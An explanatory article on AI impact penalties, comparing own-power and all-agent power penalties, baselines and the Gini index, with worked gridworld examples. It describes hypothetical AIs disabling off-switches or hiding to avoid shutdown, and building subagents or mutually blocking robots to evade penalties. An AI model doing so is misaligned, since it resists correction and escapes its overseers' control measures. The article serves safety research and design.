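# Penalizing changes in every agent's power, rather than only an AI's own

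## Why would anyone count the power of agents other than the AI?

Designers subtract an impact penalty from an AI system's reward when its actions disturb the world more than its task requires. Researchers have worked on such penalties since at least 2016, mainly as a fallback for when nobody can state exactly what the AI should care about. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the hope that it may be easier to get an AI to avoid large changes than to give it the full range of human values.

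Power here means an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent is anything one can model as choosing among actions, such as an AI system, a person, or, on some accounts, a firm or a state. An own-power penalty applies to changes in an AI's own power, while an all-agent penalty applies to changes the AI causes in the power of any agent on a list, including itself. The all-agent penalty responds to a gap in the own-power penalty, which lets an AI keep its own measured power low while giving power to something else, such as a machine it builds to do the work.

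### States, rewards and attainable utility

Most work on impact penalties uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual description. At each time step, the world is in some state. For a robot on a grid, the state is the position of the robot and every object around it. The agent picks an action, such as moving one square east, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The agent also receives a reward, a number such as 1 for reaching the goal square and 0 for anything else. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state.

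The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 eight steps away is worth 0.9^8 today, or about 0.43. The discounted sum of the agent's rewards is its return, and the value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. If a robot is eight steps from a reward of 1, the value of its state is about 0.43 under a policy of walking straight there and 0 under a policy of standing still.

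Attainable utility is the return an agent would get if it dropped everything else and pursued a particular goal as well as it could from its current state. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives everyday examples. Spilling paint in a factory lowers attainable utility for every goal that involves a clean floor, and a person who goes hiking can no longer reach the airport as quickly, whether or not they have a flight to catch.

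### Power and empowerment

Power, on the most common formal account, is attainable utility averaged over many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, motivate this with money, which helps with many goals and so confers power, and with physical restraint, which makes most goals harder and so removes it. Their formula for the power of an agent in state s is

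POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the attainable utility for reward function R, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck forever in one state gets 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will take the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. Power depends on which reward functions go into the average, and with a sufficiently odd choice, even an agent in a dead end has the maximum power.

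Empowerment is an older measure of power that doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it keeps an option available. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry about what it later senses. If nothing happens by chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. If a robot in a maze can end up on any of eight squares within its time limit, it has 3 bits of empowerment. If it is walled in on all sides, it has 0.

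Empowerment and goal-based measures of power can disagree badly. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a goal-based measure from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). The goal-based measure estimates the discounted probability that a person would attain each goal they might hold if they tried, and combines the results on a logarithmic scale. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. The measure uses a model of how people actually behave, whereas the standard definition of attainable utility assumes that they act perfectly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an interface offering enormous control over details that matter to no goal, such as a panel that controls a thousand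 coloured lamps but not the door, can score higher on empowerment than one that lets a person attain every goal they might have. In simulated random environments that excluded such constructed cases, the two measures were still only loosely related and agreed on the best state about half the time.

### Why charge an AI for its own power?

The case for penalizing power starts from the observation that power is useful for almost anything. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for optimal policies, which perfectly maximize their reward function. In environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a wide range of options open. The theorem does not cover trained systems, which are not optimal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, finds a "non-trivial grain of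 truth" in the claim that power serves most final goals, but leaves open whether real AI systems will have goals that make them dangerous. It adds that when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, power is partly rivalrous, since one agent can secure an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. An AI that gains power in that situation will, to some extent, be taking it from others.

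If that is right, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has much the same reason to gather power as an AI with a good one. Designers who cannot be sure of getting the goal right can instead try to build an AI that gains nothing from power, and so has less reason to seize it. They do not need to know the correct goal to do this. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a survey of research directions, lists this approach under power aversion.

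The best-known own-power penalty is attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*. In its simplest form it replaces the AI's reward for taking action a in state s with

R(s,a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

R(s,a) is the ordinary reward for the task, and ∅ stands for doing nothing, an action that the method assumes is always available. The designers also supply a set of auxiliary goals, which they use only to measure what the AI is able to do, not as goals for it to pursue. Q_i(s,a) is the AI's attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now and then pursues goal i as well as it can. Q_i(s,∅) is the same quantity if it does nothing now and starts pursuing goal i one step later. The difference between them is how much the action changes the AI's ability to achieve goal i. The vertical bars make this difference positive, so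 the method penalizes both rises and falls. These changes are summed over all the auxiliary goals, and the weight λ sets how much the total matters compared with the task.

The published version also divides the sum by the AI's total attainable utility under inaction, Σ Q_i(s,∅), so that the penalty does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose the AI's attainable utilities for two auxiliary goals are 0.4 and 0.5 if it does nothing, and 0.7 and 0.4 if it takes some action. The absolute changes sum to 0.4. Dividing by 0.9 gives about 0.44, and with λ = 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the penalty reduces the AI's reward by about 0.3.

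Turner and colleagues use a case about shutdown to argue for penalizing increases in an AI's attainable utility as well as decreases, even though it may seem harmless for an AI to get better at the right goal. Suppose the AI predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can achieve none of the auxiliary goals, so hiding in the factory raises its attainable utility for all of them. A penalty on decreases alone would not apply to hiding.

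The method's original aim was broader than limiting power. It was meant to keep an AI with a badly specified reward from doing irreversible damage before its designers could correct the reward. Tests in five small gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves between squares, checked whether the AI would do things like wedge a crate into a corner or bump into a pacing human on its way to a goal. As few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. However, the AI never finished its task when the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and removed the AI's ability to achieve any auxiliary goal, which incurred a penalty of exactly λ against a task reward of 1. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applied the method to larger environments built on Conway's Game of Life,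 a grid of cells that evolve by simple rules, and explicitly presented it as part of an attempt to build AI that does not seek power on its own account.

### Compared with what?

Impact research measures change against a point of comparison called the baseline, and much of a penalty's effect on an AI's behaviour depends on which baseline is used. The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the AI started, works poorly when things other than the AI also cause changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a hungry person will eat a dish when it reaches the end of the belt. An AI penalized for any departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because leaving the sushi uneaten keeps the world closer to that state.

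Two other baselines avoid this by comparing the world with what would have happened without the AI's action. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in had the AI done nothing from the start. In the restaurant, the person eats the sushi either way, so the AI has no reason to interfere. But Krakovna and colleagues found a different problem, which they call offsetting. Suppose an AI is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt that will carry it to its destruction. The vase would have broken had the AI done nothing, so the unbroken vase counts as a deviation at every step after the rescue. The AI can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

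The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the AI had acted as it did up to the latest step and then done nothing at that step. With this baseline, the AI receives a penalty for each action only once, when it acts, so smashing the rescued vase does not cancel the penalty for rescuing it. The formula for attainable utility preservation uses this baseline, since Q_i(s,a) and Q_i(s,∅) both start from the current state s.

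Comparing an action with only one step of inaction can understate how much the AI gains from it. Turner and colleagues describe an AI that its designers will shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, disabling the switch at the first step should count as a very large gain. The one-step comparison gives it only a small penalty, because an AI that waits one step can still disable the switch at the next. At the paper's default discount factor of 0.996, the unscaled penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Designers usually address this with an inaction rollout, which assumes that the AI does nothing for some further steps after either choice and compares its prospects at the end. Inaction can also be a poor standard of safety. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car about to enter a bend,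 which would crash if it did nothing.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a January 2026 workshop paper by Nayebi, still uses the stepwise baseline, in a version of attainable utility preservation for an AI that cannot see the full state of the world. This version is one of five objectives, ranked in strict order of priority, that are together meant to keep the AI open to correction and shutdown.

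### A subagent takes the short route

All of these calculations concern only what the AI itself could achieve. In *Subagents and impact measures*, a sequence of posts mostly from February 2020, Armstrong used a small gridworld to show how much they can leave out. A subagent here is an agent that an AI builds or programs to pursue the AI's goal.

The AI moves one square per turn and can handle objects in adjacent squares. It can assemble three loose parts nearby into a second robot with the same abilities. A blue button lies to the east, and the AI's task reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on it. The only auxiliary goal is to press a red button elsewhere, with an auxiliary reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on it. The AI starts eight moves from the red button, so its attainable utility for pressing it is γ^8.

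Under the inaction baseline, Armstrong first penalizes only increases in the AI's attainable utility. Nothing in this world moves unless the AI moves it, so the baseline is always the starting state, where the attainable utility is γ^8. When the AI is d moves from the red button, its attainable utility is γ^d, and the penalty is the amount, if any, by which γ^d exceeds γ^8. The AI can move farther away without penalty, but each step closer than eight squares increases the penalty. With γ = 0.9, standing right beside the red button would give an attainable utility of 0.9, compared with a baseline of 0.43, for a penalty of 0.47 before weighting.

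The short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one. If the penalty's weight is high, the AI does better to take a winding, 28-move corridor instead. This route incurs no penalty because it has a one-way door near the end. The squares beyond the door are close to the red button, but a robot that has gone through cannot come back to press it. The AI's reward for the task by this route is γ^28, or about 0.05.

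The AI could instead build the subagent and program it to go straight down the short corridor to the blue button, which takes nine moves. If building takes fewer than 19 turns, the subagent presses the button sooner than the AI could by walking the long route. If building takes five turns, the AI's reward is γ^14, about 0.23, which is more than four times what it could get by walking.

The AI meanwhile stays at its starting point. When the subagent is on the square just above the red button, it could press the button in one move, so its attainable utility for the red goal is γ. The AI's is still γ^8, because the subagent is programmed to pass the button without stopping and the AI's best option for the red goal is still to walk the eight squares itself. The penalty is zero because it counts only changes in the AI's attainable utility.

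This works only if the AI gives up some control. If the subagent would obey a shouted "go south", then shouting would be the AI's best plan for pressing red, its own attainable utility would jump to γ, and the penalty would return. So the AI has to fix the subagent's program early and make it hard to change, and Armstrong has it attach the subagent's legs last. The subagent must also stay off the red button, since the AI could otherwise get the red reward by waiting. Within those limits, the subagent can be worth building even when it saves no time. Without the one-way door, the AI incurs a penalty on the last stretch of the long route as well, but it incurs none if it stays put and sends the subagent.

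The stepwise inaction baseline gives even less protection once the subagent exists. If the AI then does nothing at every step, its actual state is always the same as the baseline state, so it receives no penalty whatever the subagent does, even if the subagent presses the red button. The AI therefore only has to avoid a penalty while building the subagent, and Armstrong describes ways to time and program the construction so that the AI's attainable utility never changes.

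The toy world shows where the penalty fails. Naiff and Goel explain that penalties of this type refer to the agent's own states and actions and leave out the subagent's. Calculating the other robot's power would have revealed the power it had in the corridor. But one toy world with one auxiliary goal cannot show how often a real system would find a plan that uses a subagent this way, or how hard the plan would be with hundreds of auxiliary goals to hold steady at once.

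Armstrong concluded that one would like to add the subagent's attainable utility to the penalty somehow, since a robot standing beside the red button could press it, and the AI could have programmed it to do so. This remark is the first form of the all-agent penalty. Armstrong gave no formula for the enlarged penalty and went straight on to the difficulty of defining a subagent, given that a rolling boulder might do the same job.

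No one appears to have published a complete version since. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* suggests that models could evaluate other agents' power to spot systems that are gaining more than they need, and separately that models could help penalize power-seeking, but it does not combine the two into a penalty on one AI for changes in every agent's power. The closest developed proposal, from Heitzig and Potham, would have the AI raise a combined measure of human power, with extra weight on the people who have least, rather than penalize changes in power. They object that attainable utility preservation and related methods measure what an AI's actions rule out from the AI's own perspective, when what matters is what people can do. Their measure counts many agents, as Armstrong wanted, but all of them are human, so a robot sent down the corridor would count only through its effects on people.

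## How would a penalty on every agent's power be calculated?

An all-agent penalty can reuse most of attainable utility preservation. The designers calculate the same differences in attainable utility, but for every agent on a list rather than only for the AI, and add them up:

Penalty = Σ_i w_i Σ_k |V_k^i(s) − V_k^i(s′)|

In this formula, s is the state the AI has brought about and s′ is the baseline state. i runs over the agents on the list, and k runs over the auxiliary goals. V_k^i(s) is agent i's attainable utility for goal k in state s. The weight w_i sets how heavily changes in agent i's power count. As with an own-power penalty, the designers multiply the result by λ and subtract it from the AI's task reward. If the AI is the only agent on the list and s′ is the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty is essentially attainable utility preservation in its simplest form.

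The vertical bars go around each difference separately, so one agent's gain cannot cancel another's loss. Suppose an action raises the operator's attainable utility for some goal by 0.3 and lowers a bystander's by 0.3. With weights of 1, the penalty is 0.6. If the designers added the two people's attainable utilities first and compared the totals, the penalty would be 0.

Gains and losses can also cancel out across one agent's goals, which is a reason to measure each goal separately instead of giving each agent a single power score. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can stay the same when an AI closes off one state and opens another. An AI that replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase might leave empowerment unchanged, and so incur no penalty for the vase's destruction. A sum over goals would include both those that became harder and those that became easier. It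 would still leave out joint power, which is what two or more agents could achieve by coordinating, because it measures each agent separately.

### Agents, goals and weights

The list of agents could cover the AI and a few people near it, or every person, machine, firm and state the AI might affect. If the designers fix the list in advance, it omits anything the AI builds later, so they also need a rule for adding agents. The natural rule is to give a new robot an attainable utility of zero in the baseline state, where it does not exist, so that all of its power counts as a change.

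The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the agents want. Turner and colleagues used 30 random goals by default, each of which gave every state of the gridworld a reward between 0 and 1. Heitzig and Potham require only that every possible state satisfy at least one goal on each person's list. An all-agent penalty could use the same goals for every agent or a different set for each.

V_k^i also depends on what the other agents, including the AI, do while agent i pursues its goal. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, show how much this can matter. They trained AI assistants to help a user in small gridworlds that also contained a bystander. They then measured a version of the bystander's empowerment, defined as how much information the bystander's actions carried about the state of the world three steps later. For comparison, they calculated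 the same quantity with an assistant that acted at random.

The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in between 27% and 96% of layouts, depending on its abilities and training. Both extremes came from assistants with the same abilities, which included freezing the bystander for three steps. The assistant that inferred and pursued the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, while the one that maximized the user's empowerment did so in 27%. A person's power therefore depends on the AI's policy as well as on the state of the world. A calculation that assumes the AI does nothing from now on would miss that an open corridor is of little use to someone the AI will freeze at the entrance.

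The simplest choice is to weight everyone equally. Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant rewarded for the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This rewards power rather than penalizing changes in it, but it requires the same decision about w_i. In 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the equal-weight version raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers call the choice of weights "non-trivial" because there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize.

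Designers can also use the weights to measure proportional changes, by dividing each agent's total by its attainable utility in the baseline state. A one-unit change then counts for more if the agent has little power. Either way, the sum assumes that units of power are comparable between agents. Naiff and Goel suggest rating an action's impact as the person it affects most would judge it, instead of adding up impacts across people. Applied to power, this would replace the sum over agents with the largest change in any one agent's power.

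The overall weight λ should also depend on how many agents are on the list, because the penalty adds up the changes in their power. If an action changes the power of 1,000 people by the same amount each, the penalty is 1,000 times as large as it would be for one person, so a value of λ that suits a small household could stop an AI from doing anything in a city. Naiff and Goel describe starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI completes its task. They warn that this works only if there is a range in which the AI is both useful and safe, and if people can tell when the AI has left it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ of attainable utility preservation with one that adjusts while the system runs, which gives formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

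### The baseline

Covering more agents does not fix the main weakness of the stepwise inaction baseline, which is that the penalty is zero whenever the AI does nothing. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post in Armstrong's sequence on subagents, makes this point about all penalties that use the baseline without further adjustments, at least where nothing happens by chance. Covering more agents does add a penalty when the AI finishes building a robot, because this leads to a different state from doing nothing at that step. The penalty then counts the power the robot has on completion, but not any power it gains afterwards while the AI does nothing.

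In a comment on the post, Krakovna argued that inaction rollouts deal with much of this problem. If a subagent achieves one of the auxiliary goals during the rollout, the AI is penalized for building it, provided the goal counts no matter who achieves it. Armstrong replied that this restricts the subagent's actions but not its abilities. The AI would be penalized if the subagent pressed the red button, but not if it acquired the ability to teleport.

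That reply concerns penalties that measure only the AI's attainable utility. If the robot is on the list, V_k^i for the robot already measures what it could do, so the penalty would rise if a rollout predicted the robot's new ability to teleport. The AI incurs this penalty when it builds the robot, before the robot gains the ability, so the penalty would be only as accurate as the prediction.

With the inaction baseline, s′ is a world in which the AI never built the robot. The penalty counts the robot's power at every step for as long as the robot exists, and grows as the robot becomes more capable. The drawback is that this baseline can encourage offsetting. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, every penalty that used this baseline and counted both rises and falls gave the AI a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt, although one version sometimes avoided this when it counted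 only falls. An all-agent penalty could similarly give an AI a reason to take power back from people. Suppose an AI lends its operator a device to complete a job. After the AI has received its reward, the penalty still counts the operator's extra power at every step, so the AI has a reason to take the device back.

### Rises, falls or both

To penalize only decreases in power, designers replace the absolute value with max(V_k^i(s′) − V_k^i(s), 0), which is zero whenever agent i is at least as able as in the baseline state. Swapping s and s′ penalizes only increases.

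Most of the evidence on whether to penalize rises in power as well as falls comes from tests with an off-switch, and it concerns the AI's own power. Turner and colleagues found that a version of their penalty that applied only to falls passed four of their five gridworld tests and failed the one in which the AI could avoid shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline: AIs penalized only for falls disabled the off-switch, while AIs penalized for both left it on. The pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where an interruption left the AI stuck instead of ending the episode. Krakovna and colleagues also note that penalizing rises can get in the way of desirable changes.

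There may be less reason to penalize increases in other agents' power, because the point of helping a person is often to increase their power. The formula can treat agents differently, so designers could penalize both increases and decreases in the AI's power but only decreases in people's power.

### A penalty on concentration

A concentration penalty takes the power of each agent, summarizes how unevenly it is spread in a single number, and charges the AI for changing that number. The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, is a familiar way to do this. If P_i is the power of agent i, n is the number of agents and P̄ is their average power, then

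G = Σ_i Σ_j |P_i − P_j| / (2n² P̄)

The double sum adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice. G is the average gap between two agents picked at random (possibly the same one twice), divided by twice the average power. It is 0 when all agents have equal power and 1 − 1/n when one agent has all the power. The penalty is G(s) − G(s′), and again designers can apply it to any change or only to a rise.

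Suppose an AI has 4 bits of power and its operator and a bystander have 3 bits each. Two of the three pairs have a gap of 1 and the third has none, so the double sum, which counts each pair twice, is 4. The average power is 10/3, so the denominator is 2 × 9 × 10/3, or 60. The Gini index is therefore 4/60, or about 0.067.

### Five actions compared

The table starts from these three agents and compares five things the AI might do. The numbers are invented for illustration. To keep the arithmetic short, each agent has one total in bits instead of a separate value for each goal, every weight is 1, and the baseline is the starting position. The own-power penalty and the all-agent sum both count rises and falls.

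| What the AI does | Power afterwards (AI, operator, bystander) | Own-power penalty | All-agent sum | Change in Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes resources for itself | 6, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | +0.100 |
| Equips the operator | 4, 5, 3 | 0 | 2 | +0.044 |
| Publishes a tool for all | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 2 | −0.067 |
| Moves ability from bystander to operator | 4, 4, 2 | 0 | 2 | +0.067 |
| Disables shared infrastructure | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.067 |

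The own-power penalty is zero for three of the five actions, including the one that takes ability away from the bystander. The all-agent sum is above zero for all five, so the AI can no longer equip its operator without a penalty. But the sum is 2 for four of the actions, so it penalizes the AI equally for publishing a tool that helps both people, equipping the operator alone, and strengthening the operator by weakening the bystander.

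Penalizing changes in only one direction distinguishes some of these actions but leaves others unpenalized. If only rises count, the sums are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the AI can disable the infrastructure without penalty. If only falls count, they are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4, and the AI can take resources without penalty. Using the largest change for any one agent gives 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2, so the public tool gets a smaller penalty than equipping the operator but the same penalty as taking from the bystander.

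The Gini index falls for the public tool and rises for the two actions that favour the operator. This difference helps only if the AI is not penalized for falls in the index. If every change were penalized, the penalty would be 0.067 for the public tool and 0.044 for equipping the operator, so the AI would be penalized more for helping everyone than for helping one person. Taking ability from the bystander and disabling the infrastructure would each also carry a penalty of 0.067.

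Penalizing only rises in the Gini index exempts the public tool, but it also lets the AI weaken everyone without penalty. Disabling the infrastructure leaves all three agents with 2 bits, so the index falls to zero. Even a penalty on any change would miss some losses of this kind, because the index depends only on the agents' relative power. If the AI halved everyone's bits, to 2, 1.5 and 1.5, the index would stay at 0.067. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power avoids this problem because it falls whenever anyone loses power.

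New agents also cause problems. If the AI builds a robot with 3 bits of power, the all-agent sum is 3, and the Gini index falls to 0.058 because there is now one more agent near the average. If the designers list the robot from the start with 0 bits, the index falls much further, from 0.3 to 0.058. If only rises in the index are penalized, the AI could build the robot without penalty under either convention, even though the robot may serve the AI's goal.

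The Gini index also depends on the unit used to measure power. The agents' 4, 3 and 3 bits correspond to 16, 8 and 8 options. In bits, taking ability from the bystander raises the index by 0.067, while equipping the operator raises it by 0.044. Equipping the operator has the larger effect when power is measured in options, raising the index by 0.119 compared with 0.056 for taking ability from the bystander. A logarithmic scale shrinks differences among powerful agents, so designers who choose bits are also choosing to give less weight to concentration of power among the most powerful.

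The two kinds of penalty can be combined. If the designers add ten times any rise in the Gini index, in bits, to the all-agent sum, the penalties for the five actions are 3, 2.44, 2, 2.67 and 4, in the order of the table. The public tool then has the lowest penalty and disabling the infrastructure the highest, but the AI still receives a penalty of 2 for the tool, the same as for gaining 2 bits under an own-power penalty.

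## Would it catch power that an AI moves to others?

Armstrong worked out in general terms which own-power penalties still work after an AI has built a subagent. A penalty for having too little power also constrains the AI and the subagent as a pair, but the pair can escape a penalty for having too much. Own-power penalties are mainly meant to stop an AI from gaining power, so the all-agent penalty has to cover the case where the pair escapes.

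### Excess power, alone and together

The result uses the inaction baseline as s′. The AI's excess power for goal k is the amount by which its attainable utility exceeds the baseline value:

Excess power of the AI = V_k^AI(s) − V_k^AI(s′)

V_k^AI(s) is the best result the AI could get for goal k by changing its own behaviour. The subagent's program stays fixed in this calculation, including its responses to whatever the AI does. Joint excess power drops that restriction and lets both machines pursue the goal as well as they can:

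Joint excess power = V_k^(AI + subagent)(s) − V_k^AI(s′)

Joint excess power is never smaller than the AI's own. The pair could achieve anything the AI could achieve given the subagent's program, because the subagent could follow that program.

Suppose the AI's baseline value is 0.5. It then weakens itself to 0.4, but it and its subagent could reach 0.6 by cooperating. A penalty on too little power applies to the AI's shortfall of 0.1, while the pair has no shortfall. The pair's shortfall can never be larger than the AI's, so a penalty that keeps the AI's shortfall small also keeps the pair's small.

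Because of the inequality, a penalty on the AI's own power can miss gains in the pair's joint power. If the AI's power stays at 0.5 while the pair could reach 0.9, the AI's penalty is zero and the joint excess is 0.4. The penalty doesn't limit how large this gap can get.

The penalty still limits what the two machines actually do. The AI's attainable utility for goal k is at least as high as the result of carrying on with its real plan. If the two machines were going to achieve goal k to a level of 0.9, the AI's own figure would be at least 0.9, and the penalty would apply. This is why the robot in Armstrong's corridor could stand next to the red button but not press it.

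Attainable utility preservation penalizes changes in both directions, so it keeps the AI and its subagent from becoming too weak together but lets them become very strong, provided they don't use that strength on the auxiliary goals. Armstrong thought this undermined the spirit of attainable utility preservation much more than the spirit of relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' penalty on losing the ability to reach states. Relative reachability is meant to preserve an AI's abilities, and a subagent does not undermine that aim.

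Armstrong also thought that a capable AI could probably exploit the gap. The AI could help its subagent disable it until its only options were to do nothing or to ask the subagent to advance one of the auxiliary goals. The subagent would be programmed to keep each goal at or below its baseline value while the AI did nothing, and to deliver exactly the baseline value if asked, though the AI would never ask. The AI's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal would then match the baseline, however powerful the subagent became. In Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020), a subagent that has learned to teleport uses such a promise to keep the AI's measured power steady.

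The joint penalty is the one designers would want to control, because a subagent with the AI's goal will cooperate with the AI, and which of the two holds the dangerous ability makes little difference to anyone else. Armstrong did not propose penalizing joint power directly, though, since that would require a way to specify what counts as a subagent.

### Counting what the recipient could do

An all-agent penalty is based on what the recipient could do, so it does not depend on whether the recipient obeys the AI. A robot beside the red button counts as able to press it even if it will walk past. If an AI gives a person access to a bank account, the person's power rises whether or not they would spend the money as the AI wishes.

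Whether a robot obeys the AI can still affect the size of the penalty. With γ = 0.9, a robot one move from the red button has an attainable utility of 0.9, and all of it counts as a change if the robot does not exist in the baseline. If the robot would also obey the AI, the AI's own attainable utility rises from 0.43 to 0.9, which brings the total change for both agents to 1.37. The AI therefore has some reason to build machines it cannot command, which is an awkward incentive because a machine that takes orders may be easier to stop.

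Measuring each agent's power separately also leaves a version of the original loophole. Suppose an AI builds two robots and programs each to block the other if it starts to pursue an auxiliary goal. Each robot then has little attainable utility as long as the calculation holds the other's program fixed. This takes away nothing the AI cares about, since neither robot was going to pursue those goals anyway. Turner had described a similar way to evade a penalty on the AI's own power, using a machine that holds the AI back whenever it detects the AI pursuing the auxiliary goal.

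### Two keys and one vault

A sum of individual power can miss power that people hold only jointly. For example, an AI might give two people one key each to a vault that opens only when they turn their keys together. Opening the vault is worth 1 and leaving it closed is worth 0. Each person's attainable utility is 0 both before and after the AI hands out the keys if the calculation assumes that the other person won't turn theirs. The all-agent penalty for this goal is therefore 0, although the pair's joint power has risen from 0 to 1.

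*A Logic of Inability* (2026) gives the same example in formal terms. Two agents each choose action a or b, and an outcome follows only if both choose a. Neither agent can guarantee the outcome alone, but together they can. The paper also proves that if two groups with no members in common can each guarantee a different result, they can guarantee both by acting together. There is no matching rule for inability, so showing that each agent is unable to do something does not show that they are unable to do it together.

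Changing the assumption about the other person does not solve the problem. If the designers assume that the other person would turn their key half the time, each person has an attainable utility of 0.5, and the sum happens to match the joint power of 1. If they assume that the other person would always turn it, the sum is 2. The penalty for handing out the same two keys can be 0, 1 or 2, depending on how the designers model people's behaviour.

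An AI penalized for the sum has a reason to divide abilities into pieces that are useless separately. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) offers an exact test for this kind of danger, at least where designers can list the outcomes they want to forbid. The designers first work out every minimal unsafe combination, which is a set of capabilities that can together lead to a forbidden outcome but becomes safe if any one is removed. A group is unsafe if its members' pooled capabilities contain any of these combinations, even if each member is safe alone. After that, checking a group takes time proportional to the number of combinations multiplied by the total number of capabilities. The test would identify the two keys immediately, but it lacks one advantage of power penalties, which don't require anyone to list the bad outcomes in advance.

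Designers could instead add joint power to the all-agent penalty by measuring what each group of agents on the list could achieve if its members coordinated. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of all sizes, counting single agents. If one of the ten is the AI, designers could save effort by measuring only the nine pairs that include it. This would detect shared power over a two-key vault if the AI had kept one key, but not if it had given one key to each of two robots.

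Joint power also overstates the danger from people who are unlikely to cooperate. It is a maximum, so a pair has at least as much as its stronger member, who could work alone. Real teams can do worse than their best member. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working in pairs, defines a tax that is positive whenever a pair scores below its better member. When GPT-5 was paired with a smaller model, its Shapley value, a standard measure of a member's share of the team's result, was only 0.668, though it scored 0.932 alone.

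The designers could weight each group's joint power by how likely its members are to cooperate. Two strangers with keys would then count for less than an AI and a robot that shares its goal. But to set those weights, they would need to know which agents share the AI's goal. That is close to identifying subagents, the problem Armstrong wanted to avoid.

### After the transfer

The baseline determines how long the AI is penalized for a transfer of power. Suppose the AI builds a robot that needs 20 steps to reach a power source, where it could immediately achieve some auxiliary goal for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the robot's attainable utility for that goal starts at 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and rises as the robot approaches the source, reaching 1 when it arrives.

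Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the AI incurs a penalty of 0.12 when it finishes building the robot, and no further penalty if it then does nothing. Under the inaction baseline, the robot's whole attainable utility counts at every step. The penalties total about 8.9 by the time the robot reaches the power source, and they continue at 1 per step while it stays there.

The one-off penalty can be larger than this. Attainable utility already includes what an agent could achieve by first making itself more powerful, discounted for the delay. At γ = 0.996, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the robot's attainable utility starts at about 0.92, so the penalty for building the robot already covers most of the power it gains later. A stepwise penalty is weakest against abilities that take a long time to develop, or that the robot gets from a source the calculation did not predict.

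Inaction rollouts are the usual remedy for delayed effects. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna suggested pairing them with an auxiliary goal that rewards reaching any state other than the one before the AI built the subagent. If nothing else in the world changes, the AI can stay in that state by doing nothing, while a rollout with a subagent will contain at least one different state, so building the subagent incurs a penalty.

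Armstrong objected that this needs a general account of what a subagent is, and suspected that no such account exists. Krakovna replied that the designers only need to recognize the starting state. Armstrong also objected that building the subagent may incur a smaller total penalty than almost any other way to do the task, because once it exists, the AI can avoid all further penalties by doing nothing. Doing nothing from the start would incur an even smaller penalty, but designers who want a useful AI will choose a penalty weight that allows it to act. At that weight, building the subagent may be the way to act that incurs the smallest penalty.

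Krakovna agreed that the penalties need comparing, and gave a reason why using a subagent might incur a smaller penalty. On a winding road, a stepwise penalty with rollouts can penalize a self-driving car every time it turns the wheel, because the car crashes in the simulated alternative. The inaction baseline doesn't penalize these turns in the same way. By handing the driving to a subagent and then doing nothing, the AI in effect switches to an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent takes over. Krakovna considered the repeated penalties a general flaw in rollouts that still needed fixing. An all-agent penalty could have the same flaw, since a crash would change the passengers' power as well as the car's.

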